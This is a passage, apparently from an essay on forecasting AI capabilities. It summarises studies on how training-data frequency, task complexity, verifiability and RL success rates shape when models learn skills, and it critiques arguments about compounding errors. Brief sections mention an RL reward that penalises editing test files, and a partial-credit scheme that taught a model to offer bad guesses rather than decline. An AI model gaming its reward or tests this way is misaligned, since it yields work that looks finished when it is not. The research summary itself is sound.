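To test whether real language models behave this way, Huang and colleagues trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was to learn a hidden ranking of 100 arbitrary tokens from pairwise comparisons. The other was to learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Versions of each task differed in how often they appeared, from roughly a thousand examples in every batch of training text to one example every ten batches.

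The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned rarer tasks. The larger models could also answer pairs they hadn't seen in training, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. For modular addition, only the larger models that saw the task often enough could answer unseen pairs.

Small models seem to fail at rare tasks partly because updates from ordinary text overwrite what they learned from one example before they see the next. Larger models have room to keep what they learned. When the researchers gave a model the same total number of examples but in bunches with long gaps between them, it learned the task less well.

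These results give some support to the critics of loss-based arguments. Even the small networks in the simplified experiments could have learned any one of the tasks alone, and learning the rare tasks would have lowered the loss. The networks didn't learn those tasks because other features lowered the loss more. A forecaster therefore has to compare how much a skill would lower the loss with how much everything else competing for the model's capacity would lower it. This competition gets weaker as models grow.

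There is less evidence about complexity than about frequency. Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in their language models, because they had no good way to measure the complexity of a natural task. Their largest model was also tiny by 2026 standards. Still, one implication of the study is that making a task more common in the training data may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. Developers choose their data, so the frequency that matters for a forecast is the one in the mixture they will use, which may be very different from the frequency on the web.

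### A skill ten times rarer doesn't take ten times as long

A model can learn a skill that is ten times rarer than another with much less than ten times as much training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other. In each, the network had to report whether the sum of certain bits in a string was odd or even. It took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task. It made rapid progress on that task only once it had finished learning the more common one, a pattern the paper calls the domino effect.

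The paper explains this with a simple model in which tasks compete for a share of each update. Task i gets a share of

p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀)

where p_i is the task's frequency, u_i is the part of it that the network has still to learn, and N₀ stands for wasted updates. If the frequencies are 1 and 0.1 and there is little waste, the rare task starts with 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%, of each update. As the network finishes the common task, u₁ falls towards zero and the rare task's share rises towards 100%. From then on, it progresses about as fast as the common task did at the start.

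The size of the delay depends on the training algorithm. In the paper's simulations, plain gradient descent took longer to learn a task roughly in proportion to how rare the task was. With an algorithm that uses only the sign of each adjustment, the rare task never took more than about twice as long as the common one. Adam, a widely used algorithm, fell in between.

Dependence between tasks can also cause the domino effect. Liu and colleagues gave a network three equally frequent tasks, the third of which combined the first two, and the network learned them in sequence. When they simulated a network with more tasks than it had room for, performance on some tasks never improved, and on others it rose and then fell.

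These results all come from toy models, so the factor of two doesn't apply to a frontier language model. But they are a reason not to use frequency to set dates. If one skill is ten times rarer than another, a forecaster has reason to expect it later, but can't conclude that it will take ten times as long.

### The order in which language models learn

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can see when the model learned each skill. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, following each for up to a trillion tokens of training.

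The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks chained simple ones together. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires both the -ing form and capital letters. The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy on it passed 80%.

The rank correlation between two models is 1 if both learned the skills in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across all 45 pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. Even Amber, trained mostly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained on a lot of code, had a correlation of 0.87. The models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to strings. They then learned to pick facts out of a passage and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge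 came later, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

This is good evidence that models learn skills in a shared order that forecasters could try to predict. It is weaker evidence for the loss-lowering rule, because the study didn't measure how common each skill was in the training data or how much learning it reduced the loss. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last place, which may have raised the correlation between models that failed at the same tasks.

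The agreement also depends on the definition of "learned". When the researchers counted a skill as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and the lowest was 0.08. Under that definition, a weak model that peaks at 10% on a task counts as having learned it at 8%. Forecasters using the shared order should therefore predict when models will pass a fixed accuracy.

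Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases they learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes do a combined task without working through its steps, which might explain some of these exceptions. A missing prerequisite is therefore a reason to expect a model to learn a skill later, but it doesn't rule the skill out.

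A model that has all the prerequisites for a combined task may still fail to learn it. Most models never learned the combined tasks that involved spelling a word backwards, for example, although a child who can spell "running" can write "gninnur" with a little care. The researchers could predict a model's progress on a combined task without testing the model on it, by using the learning curves of tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. These predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only the simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so knowing when a model learned the parts left considerable uncertainty about when it would combine them.

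In mathematics, we can compare the order in which models and people learn skills. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated problems for 44 skills from the US school curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade, and gave them to checkpoints of the model Pythia 12B. Early on, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5. Later it also did well on first-grade word problems. According to Liu and colleagues, further work by the MathCAMPS group found that models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, even though they see their training data in random order.

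The match is only approximate. About halfway through training, Pythia started to become proficient at a sixth-grade skill, evaluating expressions with whole-number exponents. By the end, it had reached 30% accuracy on only seven of the 44 skills. Finished models from many developers averaged 59% on the fifth-grade problems and 78% on the sixth-grade ones. Fifth-grade mathematics includes many fraction problems, which take several steps, while squaring a small whole number takes one step and a model can memorise many of the answers. Counting steps would probably give better forecasts here than going by school grade.

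### Signs of pretraining in finished models

The order of learning matters to forecasters mostly because it may show up in what finished models get right and wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same complexity. They also expected it to do better when the correct answer was probable text, with a smaller effect for probable input.

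Most of the eleven tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for common and rare cases, so differences in complexity can't easily explain the results. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times more common online than a shift of two. The two shifts are equally easy for anyone who knows the method, but both models were much better at decoding the shift of 13.

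The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy on the probable version | Accuracy on the improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

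The mistakes were often fluent sentences. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message encoded by shifting each letter 12 places. The correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer). The first term measures how well the answer fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely the sentence is as ordinary text. Suppose a model has only partly learned the cipher, so that P(input | answer) is three times as high for the right answer as for a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is ten times as likely in ordinary text, the odds of the right answer are 3 to 10, or a probability of 23%. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, P(input | answer) would be zero for the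 wrong sentence, and how common that sentence is wouldn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, and they were wise not to call any impossible. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason using RL. It did far better than the older models on rare variants. For example, it scored 99.9% at making acronyms from the second letter of each word, against 100% for ordinary acronyms, which use the first letter.

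The effects of pretraining had become smaller but remained. In decoding shift ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% when the answer was very improbable to 92% when it was very probable. It got nearly all of the unusual acronyms right, but used far more tokens to make them. On a harder sorting task that used only words beginning with the letter i, o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

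These scores are now out of date. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run Python code as one possible solution, and scaffolds now commonly allow this. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however strange the sentence. The results are still useful to forecasters because they show what happened when developers changed the training. Accuracy on the rare variants rose a lot in a short time, though any remaining gaps favored the common variants, as pretraining would predict. Rarity helped forecast which version of a task would be harder, but it was a poor guide to how long models would keep failing at the harder version.

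### Similar text can hide a hard task

As a shortcut, a forecaster might check whether a task looks like the training data. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested this by comparing two large training datasets with the tasks in standard benchmarks, using several measures of similarity, including overlap in vocabulary and in meaning. It then checked whether models trained on those datasets did better on the more similar tasks.

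On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of benchmark tasks, no measure of a task's similarity to the training data had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy for any model. Within a single task, models were no more accurate on the questions that most resembled something in the training data. The measures also gave inconsistent results about which tasks were similar to the training data.

Similarity to the training data did matter when the researchers kept the task the same and changed only the language. Pythia-6.9B, which was trained mostly on English, was better at sorting forum posts by topic in English than in translation, and its accuracy tended to fall as the researchers translated more of each post. Differences in difficulty across a mixed benchmark can easily hide this effect, but here the difficulty stayed the same.

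One of their examples shows why similarity to the training data can mislead. The model could tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but it did no better than chance at telling whether the post was written before or after noon. The posts resembled the training data equally in both cases. A post about bicycles contains many words that reveal its topic but hardly anything that reveals the time of day, so predicting its words would teach a model very little about when people write.

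This doesn't contradict the results on frequency, because Huang and colleagues counted examples of a particular task, while Yauney and colleagues measured how closely the benchmark text resembled the training data. Yauney and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models did better on arithmetic and factual questions when the numbers or names in them were more common in the training data. Their own test only covered models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and all the benchmarks may have been similar enough to the training data that the remaining differences hardly mattered. Still, it shows that a forecaster can't infer much from a subject being "all over the internet".

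### What a forecaster should ask

The forecaster should first estimate how often the skill appears in the data that developers will train on, counting only places where having the skill would help predict the next token, not every mention of the subject. For example, the web contains a huge amount of writing about music, but little of it requires turning a recording into a score. Recordings of speech with matching transcripts are probably far more common than recordings of music with matching scores. This part of the forecast would have to change if developers commissioned or generated a large set of matched scores.

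The next factor is the skill's complexity, meaning how many separate things a model has to learn and whether learning only some of them helps. To transcribe a song, a model has to handle several instruments playing at once, along with pitch, rhythm and notation conventions. Transcribing one clear speaker involves handling fewer things at a time, and even a crude knowledge of common words lowers the loss. How hard a task feels to a person is a poor substitute for listing what the model has to learn, as the example of words spelled backwards shows.

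The forecaster should then identify the skill's prerequisites and test current models on each one. If a model can't yet write down a single melody played on a piano, it probably won't learn to transcribe a whole band next. If it can do each prerequisite separately, the full task is a reasonable candidate for what it learns next, though combining the prerequisites may still take a while.

For music and speech, all three answers point the same way, so the forecaster can rank speech first with some confidence. This fits the results on the Remote Labor Index, where models still couldn't transcribe music. The answers often conflict, for example when a common skill has many parts and a rare one has few. None of these studies provides a formula for weighing how common a skill is against how many parts it has, except in a toy model. Developers can also teach a skill by RL after pretraining if they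 can check the model's answers, and that can move a rare skill ahead of a common one.

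## Which tasks can be checked and practised

How much a model improves at a skill through reinforcement learning depends largely on how easily developers can score its attempts and on whether any of those attempts succeed. A forecaster can often roughly estimate both without inside information.

### The cost of a score

Slow or expensive scoring limits how much a model can practise. If a program takes one second to test a piece of code, a developer running it on 1,000 machines can score about 86 million attempts a day. If a person needs five minutes to compare two versions of the tree-care company's animated advertisement, 100 people working eight-hour days can make 9,600 comparisons a day. The developer could hire more people, but Toner points out that complicated tasks need specialised graders, which rules out cheap mass labelling.

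For a forecaster, how easily a task can be checked matters more than whether it has one correct answer. Toner gives the example of whether chemists can make a certain substance by a certain series of reactions. That question has a right answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that has to meet certain constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether it meets them.

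### Verifier's law

"Verifier's law" comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) by Jason Wei, a researcher who helped create OpenAI's o1. Wei starts by noting that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, while checking a finished grid is trivial. For other tasks, the difference disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

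According to Jason Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Wei divides verifiability into five properties. The table gives rough judgements of how three tasks score on each, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). One task is Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. The others are making the tree-care advertisement persuasive and inventing a diet that improves people's health.

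| Property | What it requires | Hexagons | Advertisement | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks real quality | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions by how good they are | 2 | 1 | 2 |
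| Total | | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The hexagon problem is ideal for checking and practice because a program can quickly check whether the small hexagons overlap or stick out, then rank the valid answers by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve system solves problems like this by repeatedly proposing answers and checking them. Viewers can judge the advertisement, but only slowly and roughly. The diet would take years to test, and the results would be hard to interpret because people stray from diets and fall ill for other reasons, but diets are easy to rank by their effect on weight or blood pressure.

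The advertisement and the diet score only one point apart, although a developer could collect thousands of reactions to advertisements before the first diet trial finished. The total is misleading because a very bad score on one property can cancel out good scores on the others. A forecaster will usually learn more from a task's worst property than from its total.

### Answer keys and test suites

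Developers can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a set of competition problems, a program can mark any final answer instantly. A good set of tests does the same for code, which would otherwise need a careful reader. The key or tests can be reused for every attempt, so if a specialist spends ten hours writing tests for a task and the model attempts it 10,000 times, each attempt takes 3.6 seconds of the specialist's time.

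Preparation doesn't always help this much. Wei notes that if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones would be enough to check many answers but not all. For the tree-care advertisement, a developer could write tests for the length, the timing and the spelling of the company's name. But the advertisement could pass them all and still put customers off, and practising against these tests wouldn't reward a model for making it appealing.

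Another option is to have a language model grade the attempts. Toner points out that this can be done for almost any task, but that the grades may not track what the developer cares about. A model can sometimes judge work that it couldn't have produced, just as people who can't design a logo can still tell a professional one from an amateur one. Developers have to test whether a model can grade a particular task well. A forecaster should therefore allow for a task's verifiability to change, especially where a good grader would be worth a lot of money.

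### RL needs some early successes

Even a perfect check is useless if every attempt fails. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

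Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of G attempts, that chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
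| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A model that succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time has a 6% chance of getting at least one of 64 attempts right, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance. Both models would look like failures on a benchmark, but RL would almost always have a success to reinforce in the stronger model and rarely in the weaker one. A forecaster should therefore pay attention when a score rises from almost nothing to a few percent on a task that developers can check easily, because RL may soon raise it much further.

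RL can stall without early successes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to RL on a small budget, describes a first serious run in which the task was so far beyond the model that the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 training steps. Verma solved this by starting with an easier task and working up. But a model can still learn when most steps earn no reward. In a later run on hard competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps had zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped it before realising that the model was learning steadily from the rest.

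A zero score can also have a trivial cause. Verma trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At first every attempt failed because the software cut answers off at 256 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. *VeriGraph* (2026) reports a similar problem in training agents to analyse data. The untrained model often broke the required output format, and many attempts therefore failed before they could be graded. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, a forecaster should check whether its answers were wrong or whether they failed because of length limits or formatting.

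A model's starting success rate isn't enough to predict how much it will improve with practice. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,048 mathematics problems and tracked its success on each one. Among problems with similar starting rates, the model improved steadily on some and stayed flat or got worse on others. The researchers then removed the problems that the model had already mastered, never learned or got worse at. Training on the remaining 41% matched the accuracy of training on the full set in 3.6 times fewer steps.

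When the researchers retrained the model on two smaller sets of problems, the problems that appeared in both mostly behaved the same way, which suggests the differences were not just luck. But the researchers had to train the model to find out which problems it would learn. A short trial run gave a good approximation, but outside forecasters can do that only with models they can train.

### Ways around a zero success rate

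Developers can sometimes get a useful signal from attempts that all fail. In *T1* (2026), researchers trained an agent on long tasks in a computer terminal, many of which it could never finish. They gave it credit for each test it passed, so a nearly complete solution scored higher than a hopeless one. This worked only because they had built their tasks with many separate tests. Another set of terminal tasks they considered had too few.

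Developers can also score the steps a model takes. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of four attempts to fix a bug that all fail the final test. An attempt can still earn a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and lose points for destructive commands or for editing the test files. The four attempts then have different scores, so the model can learn from them.

Partial credit can teach bad habits, though. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) compares two models trained to find counterexamples, which must meet all of a theorem's conditions but violate its conclusion. One model got partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, and the other was rewarded only for full success. Both succeeded about half the time, but the model with partial credit had learned that a bad guess earned more reward than declining to answer. It declined only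 2% of the time, against 10% for the other, and more often offered objects that met the conditions without violating the conclusion.

Xia and colleagues instead trained a second model to write hints based on the problem, a failed attempt and the correct solution. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the first model might have thought of, but a hint that writes out the factors does the important step for it. To tell such hints apart, the researchers measured how much more likely each correct attempt was with the hint than without it. If the natural logarithm of that ratio averages ρ, and the model succeeds with probability p_h with the hint, its success rate without the hint is at least p_h × e^(−ρ). With p_h at 50% and ρ at 3, this minimum is about 2.5%, which is enough for ordinary RL to start working.

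On several benchmarks, this method did better than ordinary GRPO and earlier ways of giving hints. But the model that writes the hints needs a correct solution as input, so the method can't help with problems nobody has solved.

### Checking while the model works

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt argues that when a task is easy to check, companies can train a model more on it, and the finished model can test its own work, fix what fails and carry on. Greenblatt had underestimated how much these two advantages would help together.

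If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes 64 attempts, it can find a correct answer 96% of the time with a reliable test. If it can't tell the attempts apart and picks one at random, it will be right only 5% of the time. Toner describes OpenAI using something like this for its o3 model, which attempted each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark 1,024 times, used an undisclosed method to choose an answer, and scored 88%.

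On a large software project, the model usually repairs its work instead of starting again. It writes tests, runs them and fixes whatever fails, so a bad early decision does little lasting damage if a later test exposes it. In early 2026, Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each have taken people 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, although the code was poor.

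It did much worse on an AI research task that involved improving something people had already optimised well. It made only between a few days' and slightly more than a week's worth of progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's estimates for tasks that Greenblatt didn't name, so they are weak evidence about exact amounts. The difference is still large enough to take seriously, given that both kinds of task were easy to check.

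Greenblatt also distinguishes between tasks that a model can check itself and tasks that only its developer can check, for instance with a hidden answer key. Models seem to be far better at the tasks they can check. Whether a developer can easily check the remaining tasks makes less difference. If that is right, a forecaster needs to ask whether the model will have a test available while doing the job. A developer could pay viewers to score thousands of practice advertisements, but a model making one for a client would have to judge its appeal without those viewers' scores.

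Greenblatt uses "taste and judgement" to mean making sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious. Greenblatt found that models were quite bad at this in many fields, and that it was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. A possible explanation is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from RL in the same field, and doesn't carry over well to other fields. Greenblatt guessed that pretraining was progressing two or three times more slowly than AI overall, but thought it might speed up during 2026, in which case taste could improve faster too.

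### Digital, easy for humans, rich in data

Wei later gave further heuristics in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. According to the summary *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, AI progresses fastest on tasks that are digital, easy for humans and rich in data. An essay by the investor Founder Collective lists five heuristics, adding whether AI can exceed human limitations and whether there is a single objective measure of success.

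Digital tasks have an advantage because a model can repeat them quickly and cheaply, but some physical work is also easy to repeat. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) gives the example of materials research in which machines mix powders or liquids and measure the result automatically. Some office work is digital but hard to practise. Toner describes a colleague who manages research funds at a university, a job that involves awkward websites, outdated guidance and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Most of what a model would need to know for this job isn't in any file.

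Whether a task is easy for humans is the weakest of the three heuristics. Toner notes that in 2024, models that correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The heuristic works better for comparing tasks of the same kind. For example, a two-step calculation is easier than a ten-step one for most people and for models.

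Plentiful data helps with both pretraining and checking. Founder Collective contrasts translation between the 50 biggest languages, which it considers solved, with translation into Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Tlingit has little text to learn from and few translations to check against. A clear measure of success can sometimes make up for a shortage of data, because the model can then generate its own. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself.

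The heuristics can also conflict with verifier's law. Toner mentions planning a child's summer, which means choosing between camps based on their dates, their reviews and which ones the child's friends will attend. The task is digital and not intellectually demanding, but a developer would find it hard to score the plans. If models master it well before equally digital tasks that are easier to check, that would be evidence against the law.

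### Mathematics as a test of the law

Mathematics fits verifier's law well. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on the same day. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

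The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. Its proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in only a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. One of these programs took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

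But Claude couldn't have learned to prove the Riemann hypothesis by being rewarded for successful attempts, because nobody had ever succeeded. Any practice that helped must have been on other problems, so the proof is also evidence that skill can carry over from one part of mathematics to another. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude worked with Alpöge, who guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

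Checkability also doesn't explain the timing. Computers could check proofs in Lean for years before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who relied on verifier's law in 2023 might have predicted that AI would eventually solve the problem, but would have had no reason to choose 2026.

There is no human-readable version of the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to over 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The law would also lead us to expect this, since a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a mathematician would understand it. But this is only one case, and there may be no short explanation to find.

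### Freelance work as a harder test

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because people judge the results. The best score on its real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. On a strong reading of verifier's law, scores should have risen slowly, because models should improve quickly only at tasks that a program can check.

The rise has several possible explanations, and the scores alone can't show which is right. Programs can check parts of many projects, such as whether a file opens or an animation matches its soundtrack. Developers may have paid people to grade similar work, or used language models as graders. Training on mathematics and code may have made models better at freelance work in general. The better scaffold and bigger budgets also account for part of the rise.

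This test doesn't rule out the weaker claim that AI tends to get good at checkable tasks first. By November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the best model still failed almost 59% of ordinary freelance projects. The comparison is a little unfair, because the freelance figure is an average and the Riemann hypothesis is a single success in a field with many open problems that AI hasn't solved.

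### Circular evidence and a missing unit

Wei supports the law with the observation that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But people who build benchmarks want tests they can score quickly and reliably. Wei notes that almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years has had the first four properties in the table, and that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. Most of the solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to check even if ease of checking had no effect on progress.

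The condition that a task must be "possible to solve" causes a similar problem. If AI fails at a checkable task for twenty years, a defender of the law can say that the task is impossible or that AI needs more time. Wei also predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. This prediction is easier to test.

Coding and mathematics have other advantages besides being checkable. Toner notes that coding is very lucrative, that AI companies employ many people who are good at it, and that reasoning step by step often helps in both fields. Models can also learn from a lot of public code. To separate these causes, researchers could have people score a random sample of jobs on Wei's five properties before any model attempts them. They could then test whether the scores predict which jobs models master first, among jobs with similar amounts of training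 data and commercial value.

The word "proportional" implies that AI can learn a task twice as easily if the task is twice as verifiable, but Wei doesn't define a scale for either quantity. One possible unit is the number of mixed groups, meaning groups of attempts with both successes and failures, that a developer can score in a day. If a program scores 100,000 groups of eight attempts a day on a task where the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, about 800 groups will be mixed. If people score 1,000 such groups a day on a task where the model succeeds half the time, about 990 will be mixed. The model would get slightly more to learn from on the second task, even though that task is much less verifiable.

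This measure leaves out grading mistakes and the differences that Zhou and colleagues found between problems with similar success rates. But it shows why a forecaster should consider verifiability and the current success rate together.

### How far skill spills over

Verifier's law applies most directly to the tasks that a model practises. Most work has no automatic grader, so progress on it depends heavily on what Toner calls spillover, the extent to which practice on automatically graded tasks improves performance on others. Some spillover is clear. Before reasoning models existed, researchers found that adding code to the pretraining data improved performance on logical problems unrelated to code. Models that practise mathematics also learn to notice mistakes, go back and try again, which is useful in almost any task.

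The amount of spillover is harder to judge because companies rarely publish what they train on. OpenAI's Deep Research is good at searching the web and writing reports, which is neither mathematics nor code, but OpenAI trained it with RL on browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner couldn't tell whether this training was a new kind of large-scale practice or whether earlier training had made a small amount of practice enough.

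The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The rise in the Remote Labor Index would fit strong spillover, but it has other possible causes. Greenblatt's impression that taste carries over poorly between fields, the unreadable version of the Riemann proof, and the finding that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees all suggest that spillover is limited. None of this measures spillover directly. To do that, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, only one of them with extra mathematics and code, and compare them on work that neither had practised.

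Toner's best guess is that developers will find ways to grade a few more fields automatically, and that the resulting skills will carry over to other tasks well enough for small, hand-made training sets, with perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each, to teach what is still missing. Toner doesn't know how broad each set could be. If one set could teach a model to be a personal assistant, many tasks that can't be graded automatically might improve at around the same time. If developers needed separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings, each task would improve only after someone decided that a set for it was worth the cost. A forecaster would then do better to look at which tasks companies are paying people to demonstrate.

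## Testing an argument that a task is out of reach

People also use mechanism reasoning to argue that language models can't do a task and won't be able to for a long time. Three such arguments drew a lot of attention between 2022 and 2024: that errors pile up over long answers, that a model does too little computation per word to reason, and that language models can't plan. Each started from a true statement about one component of an AI system and mistakenly treated it as a limit on the whole system. The system can also use tools, written notes and repeated attempts, and developers can change it in the next round of training.

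### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides gave the probability that an answer of length n is correct as

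(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer is almost never right. In posts about the argument, LeCun accepted that training could reduce the error rate but denied that it could eliminate the problem.

The algebra is correct, and the argument passes the test for disguised intuition because it names a process and a quantity. But Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun's slide stated the independence assumption, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it strong in a 2024 interview.

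The assumption about recovery matters most. If the model, or a tool it uses, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is 37% again. The model can therefore handle tasks ten times as long with the same reliability, but success still declines with length. The size of this decline depends on the share of errors that go unrepaired, and the argument includes no estimate of that share.

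The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, at 17 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncaught error, the whole proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right. But Lean rejects invalid steps, so a model can find out which ones to fix. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a similar success without a formal proof, achieved by splitting a very long task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way.

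### The half-life of an AI agent

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied similar reasoning to whole tasks. Ord found that a very simple model fitted METR's data on time horizons reasonably well. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, so

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the human time and T is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks about one seventieth as long as its 50% horizon. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them sinks the whole, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from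 mistakes.

Ord dropped the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a re-analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve has an extra parameter, k, and can be written as 2^(−(t/T)^k). When k is 1, it is the same as the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk falls over time. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which give these success rates:

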